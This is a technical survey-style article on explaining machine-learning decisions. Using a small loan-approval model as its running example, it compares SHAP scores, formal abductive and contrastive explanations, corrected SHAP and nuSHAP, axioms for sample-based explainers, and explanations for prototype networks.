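Low debt scores zero in the comparison with (0,1,0) because both applicants have it. Either of the other two differences would have been enough for approval. The SHAP score is the average of these comparisons, and each row is easier to interpret than the average.

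The same method explains the zero in the counterexample. Feature 1 scores +1/2 when the input is compared with (0,0), −1/2 when it is compared with (0,1), and 0 in the other two comparisons. Its overall score is zero because its effects cancel out.

This defence claims less for the scores than SHAP's supporters have promised. In the talk, Marques-Silva quotes a 2010 paper by Erik Štrumbelj and Igor Kononenko, who introduced this game to machine learning. They wrote that the properties ensure that "any effect the features might have" on the output will show up in the scores. The counterexample refutes that claim. A reader can infer from a non-zero score that the feature changes some average, but can't infer anything from a score of zero.

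Another objection is that SHAP averages outputs, so it must treat classes as numbers even when they are only names. Marques-Silva compares two decision trees that are identical except that two classes are numbered 4 and 7 in the first and 2 and 3 in the second. For the same instance, the only relevant feature scores 0 in the first tree and 0.278 in the second. Setting the output to 1 for the instance's own class and 0 for any other avoids this problem. In the two-feature counterexample, this would give feature 1 a score of 1/2 and feature 2 a score of 0. But it can't help with two-class models such as the loan classifier, where the outputs are already 0 and 1.

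### One theorem, many games

Shapley's theorem guarantees a unique division only for a fixed game. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) therefore states that SHAP scores are unique for "suitable choices" of the worth function and the baseline. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) found that published methods give different scores for the same prediction because they differ in how they use the model, the training data and the context of the explanation.

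Much of the debate concerns how to treat features outside the set when features depend on each other. Suppose that half of a bank's customers have a high income and low debt, and the other half have a low income and high debt. A second model reads only the debt entry and approves anyone with low debt. An approved customer's output exceeds the average by 1/2, and three versions of the game divide this difference among the features in different ways.

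| Version | How it treats the other feature | Income | Low debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | draws it from customers who share the known value | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Interventional | draws it from all customers, regardless of the known value | 0 | 1/2 |
| Causal, if income influences debt | as in the conditional version, but only with income first | 1/2 | 0 |

In the conditional version, knowing a customer's income tells you their debt, so income gets half the credit even though the model never uses it. Some researchers accept this because the calculation then includes only customers who could exist. Others regard the model itself as the causal process, in which an input has an effect only if setting it to another value changes the output. They prefer the interventional version, which requires running the model on combinations that no customer has, such as a high income with high debt.

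The causal version in the table uses knowledge of the world rather than of the model. It counts only the orders in which causes come before their effects, so income gets the credit for the low debt it helped cause.

The three versions measure different things. "Income: 0" is true of the model's own workings, while "Income: 1/4" is true of what an observer could learn about the decision from a customer's income. If the semantics treats explanations as statements about the model, the interventional version is the natural choice, since it always gives zero to a feature that the model ignores. But its scores can still conflict with relevance. They do in the two-feature counterexample and the loan example, where the features are independent and so the conditional and interventional versions agree.

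### Counting abductive explanations

Some researchers still give each feature a score but derive it from abductive explanations. In *On Formal Feature Attribution and Its Approximation*, Yu, Ignatiev and Stuckey (2023) define a feature's formal feature attribution as the share of the instance's abductive explanations that contain it. The applicant (1,1,1) has two abductive explanations, {I,D} and {G}. Each of the three features is in exactly one of them, so each scores 1/2.

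This score is zero exactly when the feature is irrelevant, and is easy to explain to a layperson. In an example from Yu and colleagues, a small boosted-tree model predicts that a person earns less than $50,000. The abductive explanations are "education and weekly hours" and "education and marital status". Education appears in both, so it scores 1, while hours and marital status each appear in one and score 1/2. LIME and SHAP both gave some weight to the person's family relationship, which is irrelevant to this prediction, and neither ranked education first.

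One weakness is that the guarantor and income both score 1/2 in the loan example, even though the guarantor was enough alone and income was enough only with low debt. Yu and colleagues also define a weighted version, in which each explanation divides one point equally among its features and these points are then averaged across explanations. This gives income and low debt 1/4 each and the guarantor 1/2.

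Biradar, Izza and colleagues (2023), in *Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations*, took a similar approach and drew on measures of voting power. They study three indices:

- The Holler-Packel index is the number of abductive explanations that contain the feature.
- The Deegan-Packel index also counts them, but divides each by its size.
- The responsibility index is 1 divided by the size of the smallest abductive explanation that contains the feature.

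For the applicant, they give income, low debt and the guarantor scores of (1, 1, 1), (1/2, 1/2, 1) and (1/2, 1/2, 1) respectively. The first two are the scores of Yu and colleagues before division by the number of explanations.

Biradar and colleagues prove that each index is the only one that satisfies a particular list of axioms. The axioms make the assumptions behind each index explicit, but they don't determine which index to use. All three lists require that irrelevant features score zero and that renumbering the features makes no difference. They also require that a feature's score not fall when its explanations improve, which can mean that there are more of them or that the smallest is smaller. For the Holler-Packel index, a further axiom requires the scores to add up to the total number of features in the explanations, counting repeats. The index's scores add up to that total by definition,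 so the axiom gives no independent reason to prefer the index.

One can also count contrastive explanations. *Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index* (2025) introduces a family of scores called AxFi and proves that one of them is equivalent to the Deegan-Packel index of the contrastive explanations. The applicant (1,1,1) has two contrastive explanations, {I,G} and {D,G}. Her guarantor occurs in both and her income in only one, so counting them ranks the guarantor higher even without weighting for size. Two features with equal shares in the abductive explanations can therefore matter unequally for changing the decision.

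### A game about guarantees

Another approach keeps Shapley's formula but changes the game. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2025) gives a set of features the value 1 if it is sufficient for the output and 0 otherwise, and calls the results corrected SHAP scores. Shapley and the economist Martin Shubik used a game of this type in 1954 to measure voting power, giving a coalition 1 if it could pass a motion and 0 if it couldn't.

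In each order, exactly one feature raises the worth from 0 to 1 by completing a sufficient set. For the applicant (1,1,1), the guarantor does this in four of the six orders, all except the two where both other features come before it, so it scores 2/3. Income completes the set only in the order D, I, G, so it scores 1/6, and low debt also scores 1/6.

These numbers have a logical meaning. If we fix her features one at a time in a random order, a feature's score is the probability that approval becomes certain when we fix that feature. The score is zero if and only if the feature is irrelevant. A relevant feature belongs to an abductive explanation. In any order that lists the rest of that explanation first and this feature next, the feature completes a sufficient set, so its score is positive. Conversely, a feature with a positive score completes a sufficient set in some order. That set contains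 an abductive explanation, which must include the feature because the set without it isn't sufficient.

The scores don't depend on numbers assigned to the classes or on how common each input is. The table compares them with the other scores for two applicants.

| Score for income, low debt and guarantor entry | Applicant (1,1,1) | Applicant (1,1,0) |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP, all inputs equally likely | 1/12, 1/12, 5/24 | 7/24, 7/24, −5/24 |
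| Formal feature attribution | 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 | 1, 1, 0 |
| Weighted formal feature attribution | 1/4, 1/4, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 |
| Responsibility index | 1/2, 1/2, 1 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 |
| Corrected SHAP | 1/6, 1/6, 2/3 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 |

For the applicant (1,1,1), the corrected scores match those from the comparison with (0,0,0) because changing a 0 to a 1 never turns the loan model's approval into a rejection. A set of her features therefore guarantees approval exactly when the model approves an applicant with those features and 0 for all the others. For models like this, the corrected scores use only the worst reference applicant, whereas SHAP averages over all of them.

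The corrected scores also lose information. Suppose an applicant with a high income and low debt applies to two banks with simpler rules. One bank approves anyone with either advantage, and the other requires both.

| Score for each of the two features | Either is enough | Both are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected SHAP | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Weighted formal feature attribution | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Formal feature attribution | 1/2 | 1 |
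| Responsibility index | 1 | 1/2 |
| SHAP, all inputs equally likely | 1/8 | 3/8 |

A customer of the first bank could lose either advantage and keep the loan, while a customer of the second would lose the loan if either advantage were lost. The corrected scores are identical in the two cases, although SHAP's differ. A corrected score of 1/2 therefore doesn't show whether a feature is sufficient for the decision or whether the decision is sensitive to it. It shows only that the feature is relevant and how often adding it to a set of other features would complete a guarantee of the decision. The abductive explanations, {I} and {D} for the first bank and {I,D} for the second, would settle both sufficiency and sensitivity.

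Any score that is zero exactly when a feature is irrelevant is also hard to compute, so a practical program has to approximate it. *Shapley Revisited* (2025), a study of Shapley values for database queries, points out that computing such a score would determine whether a feature is relevant, which is NP-hard even for very simple classes of classifier.

### The nuSHAP experiment

*The Explanation Game – Rekindled* (Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé, 2025) presents such a program, nuSHAP, and compares it with SHAP. The 2026 overview by Létoffé and colleagues reports the same results. nuSHAP treats a set of features as sufficient if every input in a given sample that matches the instance on those features also gets the same output as the instance. It then estimates the Shapley values from random orderings of the features, with an error of at most 0.0015 at 98.5 per cent confidence.

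The test covered five kinds of model and 11 datasets, with 50 instances from each dataset (20 for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits). The researchers recorded the inputs that SHAP sampled and gave nuSHAP the same ones. They then compared the top five features in the two rankings using rank-biased overlap, a measure of agreement that gave the first few places the most weight.

The table also gives the overlap expected between two random rankings. This is about 1.78 divided by the number of features, or 0.41 for the four features of the iris data.

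| Dataset | Features | Mean overlap | Random rankings | SHAP, seconds | nuSHAP, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 4 | 0.84 | 0.41 | 0.0 | 1.5 |
| Mux6 | 6 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.0 | 1.5 |
| Corral | 6 | 0.53 | 0.30 | 0.1 | 1.5 |
| Spambase | 57 | 0.41 | 0.03 | 0.5 | 2.7 |
| Adult (census incomes) | 14 | 0.37 | 0.13 | 3.4 | 1.9 |
| Connect-4 | 42 | 0.21 | 0.04 | 21.7 | 4.5 |
| Spectf | 44 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.7 | 2.9 |
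| DNA | 180 | 0.17 | 0.01 | 23.0 | 4.5 |
| Clean1 | 166 | 0.12 | 0.01 | 6.8 | 2.7 |
| Coil2000 | 85 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 28.2 | 1.7 |
| MNIST | 784 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 281.3 | 48.9 |

The rankings from the two sets of scores agreed almost fully on iris, and on Spambase their overlap was 13 times what chance would produce. Marques-Silva and colleagues conclude that there is "essentially no correlation" between the two sets, which is true of MNIST and perhaps Coil2000, but not of the other datasets. Ranking SHAP's scores by absolute value is arguably fairer, because corrected scores are never negative. This raised the mean for DNA from 0.17 to 0.43 but made little difference on most datasets.

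They also find it surprising that the overlap never reached 1. It couldn't with their settings, because even identical rankings score only 0.97, or 0.94 with only four features. The highest values for iris, Mux6 and Corral equalled these limits, so the two programs ranked the leading features identically on some instances.

The MNIST result may partly reflect noise. The corrected scores for an image add up to 1, so the average pixel scores about 0.0013, which is less than the permitted error of 0.0015. Unless the top pixels stand out clearly, their ranking could depend on which random orders the program drew.

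nuSHAP was faster on six datasets and slower on five, and its largest savings came where SHAP was slowest. The comparison may flatter it, since it reused samples that SHAP had already drawn. Its guarantees also hold only for those samples. Mux6 and Corral are the best test of the two definitions, because each has only 64 possible inputs and the samples contained almost all of them. The mean overlaps there, 0.70 and 0.53, show that the definitions often lead to different rankings even when sampling is hardly an issue.

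Marques-Silva and colleagues take such differences as proof that SHAP is misleading, but this follows only if importance has to mean relevance. Matching rankings would not show that two scores mean the same thing, either. For the applicant (1,1,1), both methods rank the guarantor first and the other two features equal. But SHAP's 5/24 is an average change in the approval rate, while nuSHAP's 2/3 would be the probability that the guarantor completes a guarantee.

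## Can explanations be faithful and also consistent with one another?

Explanations can differ without any of them being wrong, as the rankings from SHAP and nuSHAP do. Researchers use the word "consistency" for at least four requirements, and these bear on truth to different degrees:

- Explanations of different outputs must never fit the same input. Logicians call this coherence.
- Instances with the same explanation must have the same output.
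- Repeated runs of a method on one instance must return the same explanation.
- Different methods must return the same explanation.

Repeated runs can return different abductive explanations that are all correct. For example, one run might explain the approval of (1,1,1) by {I,D} and the next by {G}. A program can avoid this variation by trying the features in a fixed order or by listing every abductive explanation. However, if two runs of SHAP average in the same way but return different scores, at least one of them is inexact. LIME's weights change with the sample, but each list of weights still describes the surrogate fitted to its own sample.

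Two methods can agree and still both be wrong, for example because they sample the same unrealistic inputs. Coherence is much more closely connected with truth than agreement is.

### Why exact explanations never clash

Two rules without exceptions can't give different predictions for the same input, because the model gives each input only one output. Sufficient sets for different outputs must therefore require different values for at least one feature. Otherwise, some input would match both sets, because the feature space contains every combination of values.

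In the loan model, the minimal rules for approval are "guarantor" and "high income and low debt". The minimal rules for refusal are "low income and no guarantor" and "high debt and no guarantor". Each approval rule conflicts with each refusal rule on at least one feature, so no applicant satisfies one of each.

Conversely, consistent explanations are faithful if they cover every input. *Axiomatic Foundations of Explainability* (Amgoud and Ben-Naim, 2022) studies lists of rules for whole classes. It requires that each rule fit at least one member of its class, that each member of a class fit at least one of its rules, and that the rules be coherent. Over the whole feature space, these requirements make every rule exact. If a rule for approval fitted an applicant whom the model declines, some rule for refusal would fit that applicant too, and the two rules would clash. Amgoud and Ben-Naim also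 prove that if no rule may contain a superfluous condition, the only explainer that meets all the requirements is the one that returns the minimal sufficient sets.

### Explanations from a sample

Few programs can check every input, so some check a sample instead. A sample-based explanation of a record is a set of its feature values such that every record in the sample with those values gets the same output. nuSHAP tests sufficiency this way. Marques-Silva notes that the approach doesn't require knowledge of the model's internals, though he concedes it has drawbacks. Testing an explanation is also fast, since the time needed grows only in proportion to the number of records times the number of features.

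Suppose the sample contains two loan records, the declined applicant (1,0,0) and the approved applicant (0,0,1). No approved record has a high income, so "income is high" explains the refusal. No declined record has a guarantor, so "there is a guarantor" explains the approval. An applicant with (1,0,1) has both a high income and a guarantor, so a reader would have to expect both a refusal and an approval.

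Both explanations are true as statements about the sample. Every high-income record in it is a refusal, and every record with a guarantor is an approval. The contradiction appears only when the reader applies them to (1,0,1), which is not in the sample. It proves that at least one of them fails over the whole feature space, but not which one. (The false one is "income is high, therefore declined".)

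The phrase "globally consistent" can obscure this limit. Rudin and Shaposhnik (2023) use it for rules that agree with all of a model's predictions on past data, and they extract such rules from credit-risk models in *Globally-Consistent Rule-Based Summary-Explanations for Machine Learning Models*. Two of these rules with opposite predictions could still both apply to a new applicant.

With only the two loan records, an explainer could avoid the clash by choosing "no guarantor" for the refusal and "guarantor" for the approval. For some samples, no choice of explanations avoids a clash.

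### Ten axioms and five conflicts

*Axiomatic Characterisations of Sample-based Explainers* (Amgoud, Cooper and Debbaoui, 2024) defines an explainer as a function that takes a model, a sample and one record from the sample, and returns a set of explanations. The paper lists ten properties one might want an explainer to have.

| Axiom | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Feasibility | Every explanation consists of the record's own feature values. |
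| Validity | No record in the sample fits the explanation but has a different output. |
| Success | Every record gets at least one explanation. |
| Coherence | Explanations of different outputs never fit the same input. |
| Irreducibility | Without any one of its conditions, the explanation would fit a record in the sample with a different output. |
| Strong irreducibility | The same, except that the input with a different output can be anywhere in the feature space. |
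| Completeness | The explainer returns every explanation that is valid on the sample. |
| Strong completeness | The explainer returns every set that is sufficient over the whole feature space. |
| Monotonicity | Adding records to the sample never removes an explanation. |
| Counter-monotonicity | Adding records to the sample never creates an explanation. |

No explainer can have all ten properties. The most important conflict is among feasibility, success, coherence and irreducibility. Amgoud and colleagues prove that these four conflict using three records in three classes. Four records from the loan model are enough to prove it with only two classes, because each record has exactly one minimal sample-based explanation.

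| Record | Output | Minimal sample-based explanation |
|---|---|---|
| (1,0,0) | declined | high debt |
| (0,1,0) | declined | low income and no guarantor |
| (1,1,0) | approved | high income and low debt |
| (0,1,1) | approved | guarantor |

For example, (1,0,0) differs from the approved record (1,1,0) only in debt, so any valid explanation of it must mention debt. High debt alone is enough, because neither approved record has it. The proof has three steps:

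1. An explainer with feasibility, success and coherence must also be valid. Suppose its explanation of a declined record also fitted an approved record in the sample. The approved record has an explanation of its own, which fits it too, and the two explanations would clash.
2. Irreducibility then rules out every valid explanation with a superfluous condition, which leaves only those in the table.
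3. Success forces the explainer to return them. But "high debt, therefore declined" and "guarantor, therefore approved" both fit (1,0,1), so the explainer isn't coherent.

Feasibility, coherence and completeness also conflict. The sample with two records proves this, because a complete explainer has to return both "income is high" and "there is a guarantor". Strong completeness conflicts with strong irreducibility because an explainer can't return every sufficient set while returning only minimal ones.

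In the two remaining conflicts, feasibility, validity, success and irreducibility rule out each form of monotonicity. In the sample with two records, the minimal explanations of (1,0,0) are "income is high" and "no guarantor". Adding the approved record (1,1,0) makes both invalid, because it fits both. The new minimal explanations are "high income and high debt" and "high debt and no guarantor", each of which had a superfluous condition before we added the record. The explainer must therefore replace everything it returned with new explanations.

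Amgoud and colleagues prove that there are no other basic conflicts between the axioms if feasibility and validity are both required. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) proves that methods for generating counterfactuals also can't satisfy all the axioms in certain sets.

### Coherence at the price of brevity

An explainer can satisfy both irreducibility and coherence if it does not have to satisfy success. In the extreme case, it returns no explanations, so none can conflict. Amgoud and colleagues prefer to give up irreducibility. They argue that legislators have recognised a right to an explanation, which requires success, and that the need to avoid erroneous explanations favours coherence.

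They prove that an explainer has feasibility, success and coherence exactly when it draws on a set of sample-based explanations that covers every record and contains no clash. Three ways of choosing such a set are fast to compute:

- The trivial explainer returns the whole record.
- The irrefutable explainer returns every sample-based explanation that clashes with no other sample-based explanation.
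- The surrogate explainer fits a simple model, such as a decision tree, that reproduces all the outputs in the sample. It then returns sufficient sets for this surrogate over the whole feature space.

One possible surrogate for the four loan records declines everyone with high debt and approves everyone else who has a high income or a guarantor. The table gives the shortest explanation from each method for the two records that caused the clash.

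| Method | (1,0,0), declined | (0,1,1), approved | Clash? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal on the sample | high debt | guarantor | yes |
| Trivial | the whole record | the whole record | no |
| Irrefutable | high debt, no guarantor | low debt, guarantor | no |
| Surrogate | high debt | low debt, guarantor | no |
| Exact, whole feature space | high debt, no guarantor | guarantor | no |

The irrefutable explanation of the approval includes low debt, which is superfluous. The surrogate's explanation of the refusal is worse because it is false of the bank's model, which approves (0,0,1) and (1,0,1) despite their high debt. The explanations are coherent because they all describe the same function, but that function differs from the bank's model.

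Irrefutable explanations can be false too. In the sample with two records, "high income and no guarantor, therefore declined" conflicts with nothing in it, but the model approves (1,1,0). On a sample, coherence guarantees only that the explanations don't contradict each other and that each is valid for the sampled records.

Amgoud and colleagues compared the methods on a dataset of 101 zoo animals with 16 features and seven classes, assuming a model that classifies every animal correctly. On the sample, "gives milk" is a minimal explanation for calling an antelope a mammal, and "has feathers" is one for calling a crow a bird. No animal in the data has both properties, but the feature space includes an instance with both, so the explanations conflict. They found an irrefutable explanation for the antelope with 14 conditions, none of which they could remove. A decision tree fitted to the data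 gave "gives milk" for the antelope and "no milk, has feathers" for the crow. These explanations are short and coherent, but a different tree that fits the same animals might give different ones.

The paper also defines fidelity, in a narrower sense than usual, as returning every set that is sufficient over the whole feature space. The explainer that returns every explanation valid on the sample has fidelity, because a rule with no exceptions anywhere has none in the sample. But it returns spurious explanations along with the real ones. None of the three coherent methods above has fidelity, and Amgoud and colleagues leave open how many of the real explanations a coherent method could recover.

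An explainer that has access only to the model's outputs on the sample can't always return all of the model's exact explanations and remain coherent. Any explanation that is valid on the sample is exact for some model that agrees with the sample, namely one that gives the same output to every input the explanation fits. The sample doesn't distinguish this model from the real one, so to guarantee that it includes every exact explanation, the explainer must return every explanation that is valid on the sample. This makes it complete, which conflicts with coherence.

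For the loan applicant, what the bank claims about its explanations matters more than whether they are short or coherent. "In our sample, everyone with high debt was declined" is short and true. An explanation that needs fourteen conditions to avoid contradicting others would tell her little about what mattered in the decision, and the bank still couldn't promise that it holds outside the sample.

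### One explanation for opposite outputs

An explanation can't account for an output if the method gives the same explanation for a different output. *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* measures how often this happens, and how often an explanation fits inputs with a different output. For an input x, it defines

> consistency = Pr( f(x′) = f(x), given that x′ receives the same explanation as x )
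>
> sufficiency = Pr( f(x′) = f(x), given that the explanation of x fits x′ )

where x′ comes from the distribution of cases that arise in practice. For rules, sufficiency is the same as precision.

Consistency and sufficiency can differ widely. Suppose a bank explains the refusal of (1,0,0) with "income is high" and explains every other decision with an exact rule. No other applicant receives this explanation, so its consistency is 1. But it also fits the three other high-income applicants, all of whom the model approves. If all eight inputs are equally likely, its sufficiency is 1/4.

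Average consistency also indicates how well someone could guess the output from the explanation alone. If it is 0.9, someone who knows the most common output for each explanation can guess correctly at least 90 per cent of the time. But a high value may still mean little. For example, if a model puts 80 per cent of inputs in one class, a method that gives every input the same explanation has an average consistency of 0.68.

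The paper's example of LIME failing uses a model that checks whether two numbers have the same sign. The points (2.5, 0.5) and (−2.5, 0.5) belong to different classes, but LIME gives them the same explanation, with a weight of 0.44 on the second number and none on the first. Near each point, the first number rarely changes sign, so only the second affects the class. A positive second number favours "same sign" near (2.5, 0.5) and "different signs" near (−2.5, 0.5). Both weights are positive because LIME computed each one for the point's own class.

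This fault partly depends on how LIME reports its weights. If both lists had referred to the class "same sign", the weights would have been +0.44 and −0.44. But a reader still wouldn't learn that the sign of the first number determines which way the second one counts.

According to the paper, SHAP is perfectly consistent. Its scores add up to the model's output minus a constant, so identical lists of scores imply identical outputs. But this holds only if SHAP scores the same class for every input. If the four combinations of signs are equally likely and SHAP scores each point's own class, both features get 1/4 at both points. Perfect consistency also doesn't require a meaningful explanation, since a method that repeated the output would have it too.

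Measuring consistency is difficult when nearly every input has its own explanation. The paper's estimator gives a score of 0 to any explanation that occurs only once. For boosted trees trained on census incomes, 98 per cent of SHAP's lists were unique, so the estimate was 0.02, although the true value is 1. Simplifying the lists made repeats more common.

| Form of the scores | SHAP: estimated consistency | LIME: estimated consistency |
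|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Rounded down to one decimal place | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| Signs only | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| Signs of the five largest scores | 0.89 | 0.72 |

The ranking of the two methods changes with the form of the scores and can also change with the population. When the researchers divided the census records into two groups with different shares of high earners, Anchors had the highest consistency in one group (0.93) and SHAP in the other (0.89). A bank would therefore have to measure the consistency of its explanations among its own applicants, in the form it sends to them.

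### Prototype networks

The same fault occurs in some models that researchers call interpretable by design. A prototype network compares patches of an image with prototypes, which are patches of training images that are typical of a class. A prototype's activation is its highest similarity to any patch of the image. The network computes a weighted sum of the activations for each class, using different weights for each, and predicts the class with the highest sum. In one such network, ProtoPNet, the explanation for a prediction consists of the prototypes with the highest activations.

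Soria, Chihani and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks*, give an example with two kinds of penguin.

| Prototype | Weight for emperor | Weight for royal | Activation, image A | Activation, image B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emperor beak | 10 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Emperor neck patch | 10 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Black back, white belly | 7 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Royal beak | 0 | 10 | 8 | 8 |
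| Royal crest | 0 | 15 | 2 | 2 |

The network classifies image A as a royal penguin, by 115 to 47, and image B as an emperor penguin, by 137 to 115. If it shows only the top prototype, the explanation for both is "royal beak, 8".

Soria and colleagues fix this by applying the definition of a sufficient set to the network's internal description of the image. An abductive latent explanation is a set of facts about this description that guarantees the class for every image that shares them. In the example, the top two prototypes are enough for image A. If the neck patch ranks second with an activation of 3, the three prototypes below it can each have an activation of at most 3. In the worst case for the royal penguin, the emperor beak and the back and belly both reach 3 and the crest is at 0, but the royal penguin still scores higher, 95 to 81. The neck patch counts as evidence for the emperor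 penguin, but the explanation must include it because it limits the activations ranked below it.

Real networks need many more prototypes. Soria and colleagues trained a ProtoPNet on each of seven datasets. On average, guaranteeing the class required about 9 top prototypes for handwritten digits, 25 for cars and 239 for birds. ProtoPNet's usual explanations, with about ten prototypes, therefore seldom guarantee the class. Wrong predictions needed longer explanations than correct ones. For cars, wrong predictions needed an average of 141 prototypes, compared with 12 for correct ones.

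They also tried explanations that state the distance between a patch and a prototype. If a patch is at distance 2 from one prototype, and that prototype is at distance 5 from a second, the patch must be between 3 and 7 from the second prototype. Such limits can together provide a guarantee, but for the bird images this took more than 10,000 pairs of patches and prototypes on average.

Explanation length depends strongly on the network's design. *Beyond L₂* (Soria, Grastien and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to other prototype networks. On the bird images, explanations needed an average of 18 top prototypes for a design called PIP-Net and 314 for a newly trained ProtoPNet. PIP-Net has few non-zero weights and no negative ones, so fewer prototypes can affect each class. On a flower dataset, however, even PIP-Net's shortest type of explanation averaged 103.

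### The three-way conflict

Zhang, He and colleagues (2022), in *Trade-off Between Efficiency and Consistency for Removal-based Explanations*, argue that explanations can't be interpretable, efficient and consistent at once. They consider methods such as LIME and SHAP, which remove features from an input and observe how the output changes. Each explanation is a surrogate g for the model f, and the three words have special meanings:

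- Interpretable means that g belongs to a chosen class of simple functions.
- Efficient means that g(x) = f(x) for the input x being explained.
- Consistent means that the method returns the same g for every input.

The conflict follows from these definitions. If a single function g equals f at every input, then g is f. But f is too complex to belong to the class of simple functions, so g can't belong to it either.

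The loan model illustrates this if only linear functions count as simple. The model returns 0 for (0,0,0), (1,0,0) and (0,1,0), so an exact linear surrogate would need a constant of 0 and weights of 0 for income and low debt. It would then return 0 for (1,1,0), but the model approves that applicant.

Zhang and colleagues argue for consistency using the example of a doctor who treats a diabetic patient with the help of an AI system. The system recommends 4 units of insulin and assigns weights of 1, 1 and 2 to three test results, A, B and C. The doctor then asks about a patient with only A and B and expects an answer near 2. The system instead recommends 3 units and assigns A and B weights of 1.5 each. The doctor has reason to complain if the first set of weights was meant to predict the recommendation without C. If it only divided up the 4 units, as SHAP's scores do, the two sets don't contradict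 each other.

Their version of consistency is also far stronger than coherence. The inputs (1,1,0) and (0,0,1) have different abductive explanations, {I,D} and {G}, but neither can conflict with the explanation of any refusal. A rule makes no prediction for inputs that don't fit it, so different inputs can have different rules without contradiction. Only surrogates, which predict an output for every input, have to be identical to agree everywhere.

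The conflict also depends on which functions count as simple. If products of features are allowed, the loan model is exactly

> f = G + I·D − I·D·G

and this one function is an efficient explanation for every applicant, though few real models have such a short formula.

Zhang and colleagues also prove a quantitative version. They divide the inputs into groups, each with its own surrogate, and add up the surrogates' errors and their differences from the average surrogate. The total can't be smaller than the error of the best single surrogate, so separate surrogates can have a lower error than that only if they differ from one another. For the loan model, the best single linear surrogate has a root-mean-square error of 0.25 when all inputs count equally.

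In practice, a few surrogates can be a good compromise. Zhang and colleagues fitted surrogates with product terms to an image classifier. With nine surrogates, each for a different group of masked images, the error close to the original image was 31.8 times lower than that of Integrated Gradients, an attribution method based on the model's gradients. A reader then has to know which surrogate applies to which images.

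The conflicts over coherence and the three-way conflict are both theorems, but they assume different restrictions. An explainer loses either coherence or minimality because it checks only a sample. A single surrogate loses accuracy because it has to be simple. Abductive explanations over the whole feature space avoid both restrictions, so they can be minimal, coherent and available for every instance. However, they are hard to compute. Even testing whether a set is sufficient over the whole space is co-NP-complete, so no known method is fast for every model.

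## Which inputs should the statement cover?

The definition of a sufficient set begins "for every x in the feature space", and changing that range of inputs can change both whether an explanation is true and how long it is. Over the whole feature space, the approved applicant (1,1,0) has the abductive explanation {I,D}. But if nobody with a high income has high debt, the model approves every high earner who could apply, so {I} is sufficient.

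Izza and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness*, distinguish three choices for what a statement about a model can cover: every combination of feature values, only the combinations that satisfy known constraints, or inputs drawn from a probability distribution, as in Anchors. A statement can also cover only inputs near the instance being explained.

A true "for all" claim stays true when we remove inputs, so a sufficient set of features remains sufficient, though some of its conditions may become unnecessary. But a "there is" claim becomes false if we remove the only inputs that made it true. The whole feature space is therefore the cautious choice for "these features were enough", but not for "changing these features could alter the decision".

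### Should impossible inputs count?

In *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True*, Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues (2022) object that exact explanations take account of combinations of feature values that never occur, such as an unmarried husband. This makes answers to "Why?" unnecessarily long. It can also make answers to "Why not?" meaningless, because they may depend on a single example of a person who could not exist.

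Izza and Marques-Silva give the main reasons for counting every input. A distribution makes some inputs unlikely but doesn't rule them out, and the data used to estimate it cover only a negligible part of the feature space. The model also returns an output for inputs its designers never expected. If a clerk enters the wrong debt figure, or the bank starts advertising to people with large mortgages, the record (1,0,0) can reach the model, which will decline it. Someone testing the software needs to know about such cases. An applicant may reasonably care only about people who could exist, provided the bank knows which people could.

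### Explanations under a constraint

Suppose high income always comes with low debt. This excludes (1,0,0) and (1,0,1) and leaves six possible inputs.

| Instance and kind of explanation | Whole feature space | Under the constraint |
|---|---|---|
| (1,1,1), abductive | {I,D}, {G} | {I}, {G} |
| (1,1,1), contrastive | {I,G}, {D,G} | {I,G} |
| (1,1,0), abductive | {I,D} | {I} |
| (1,1,0), contrastive | {I}, {D} | {I} |

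The duality between the two kinds still holds, as Yu and colleagues prove for constraints in general.

Gorji and Rubin (2021), in *Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints*, treat the model as undefined on the excluded inputs. To find its explanations with existing programs, they give those inputs the same output as the instance and explain the resulting model. For an approved applicant, this means approving (1,0,0) and (1,0,1), which turns the loan model into "I or G". Treating impossible applicants as refusals instead would make explanations longer. The guarantor would no longer be enough for (1,1,1), whose abductive explanations would be {I,D} and {D,G}.

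Gorji and Rubin prove that every ordinary abductive explanation contains one that is minimal under the constraint, so adding the constraint never makes the shortest explanation longer. It can, however, increase the number of explanations. For one tic-tac-toe position, their model had 8 explanations without constraints, 11 when no square could hold both an X and an O, and 46 when the position also had to result from alternating moves.

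Gorji and Rubin also trained a decision tree on records of 6,945 patients with head injuries. One patient's path through the tree had five conditions, and an ordinary abductive explanation had four. Two of these four were that the patient was not in the sixth or seventh age group. Since everyone belongs to exactly one age group, "in the first age group" could replace both conditions. The resulting three-condition explanation is shorter but applies to fewer patients. Gorji and Rubin return both explanations because they see no general reason to prefer one.

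### Features that stand in for others

A constraint can make a feature sufficient even if the model doesn't use it. In the earlier example, the model approves on low debt alone. If high income always comes with low debt, both {D} and {I} are abductive explanations for a high earner's approval. Cooper and Amgoud (2024), in *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints*, call explanations like {I} superfluous and show that their number can grow exponentially. For instance, a model might use only the last of eleven yes/no features, where that feature is 1 exactly when at least five of the other ten are. If all eleven are 1, any five of the first ten guarantee the output, which gives 252 superfluous explanations.

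Cooper and Amgoud remove them by comparing coverage, the set of possible inputs that an explanation fits. They drop an explanation if another sufficient set covers all the same inputs and more. {D} covers everyone with low debt, while {I} covers only the high earners among them, so they drop {I}. For the head-injury patient, the same test would keep the four-condition explanation and drop the shorter one.

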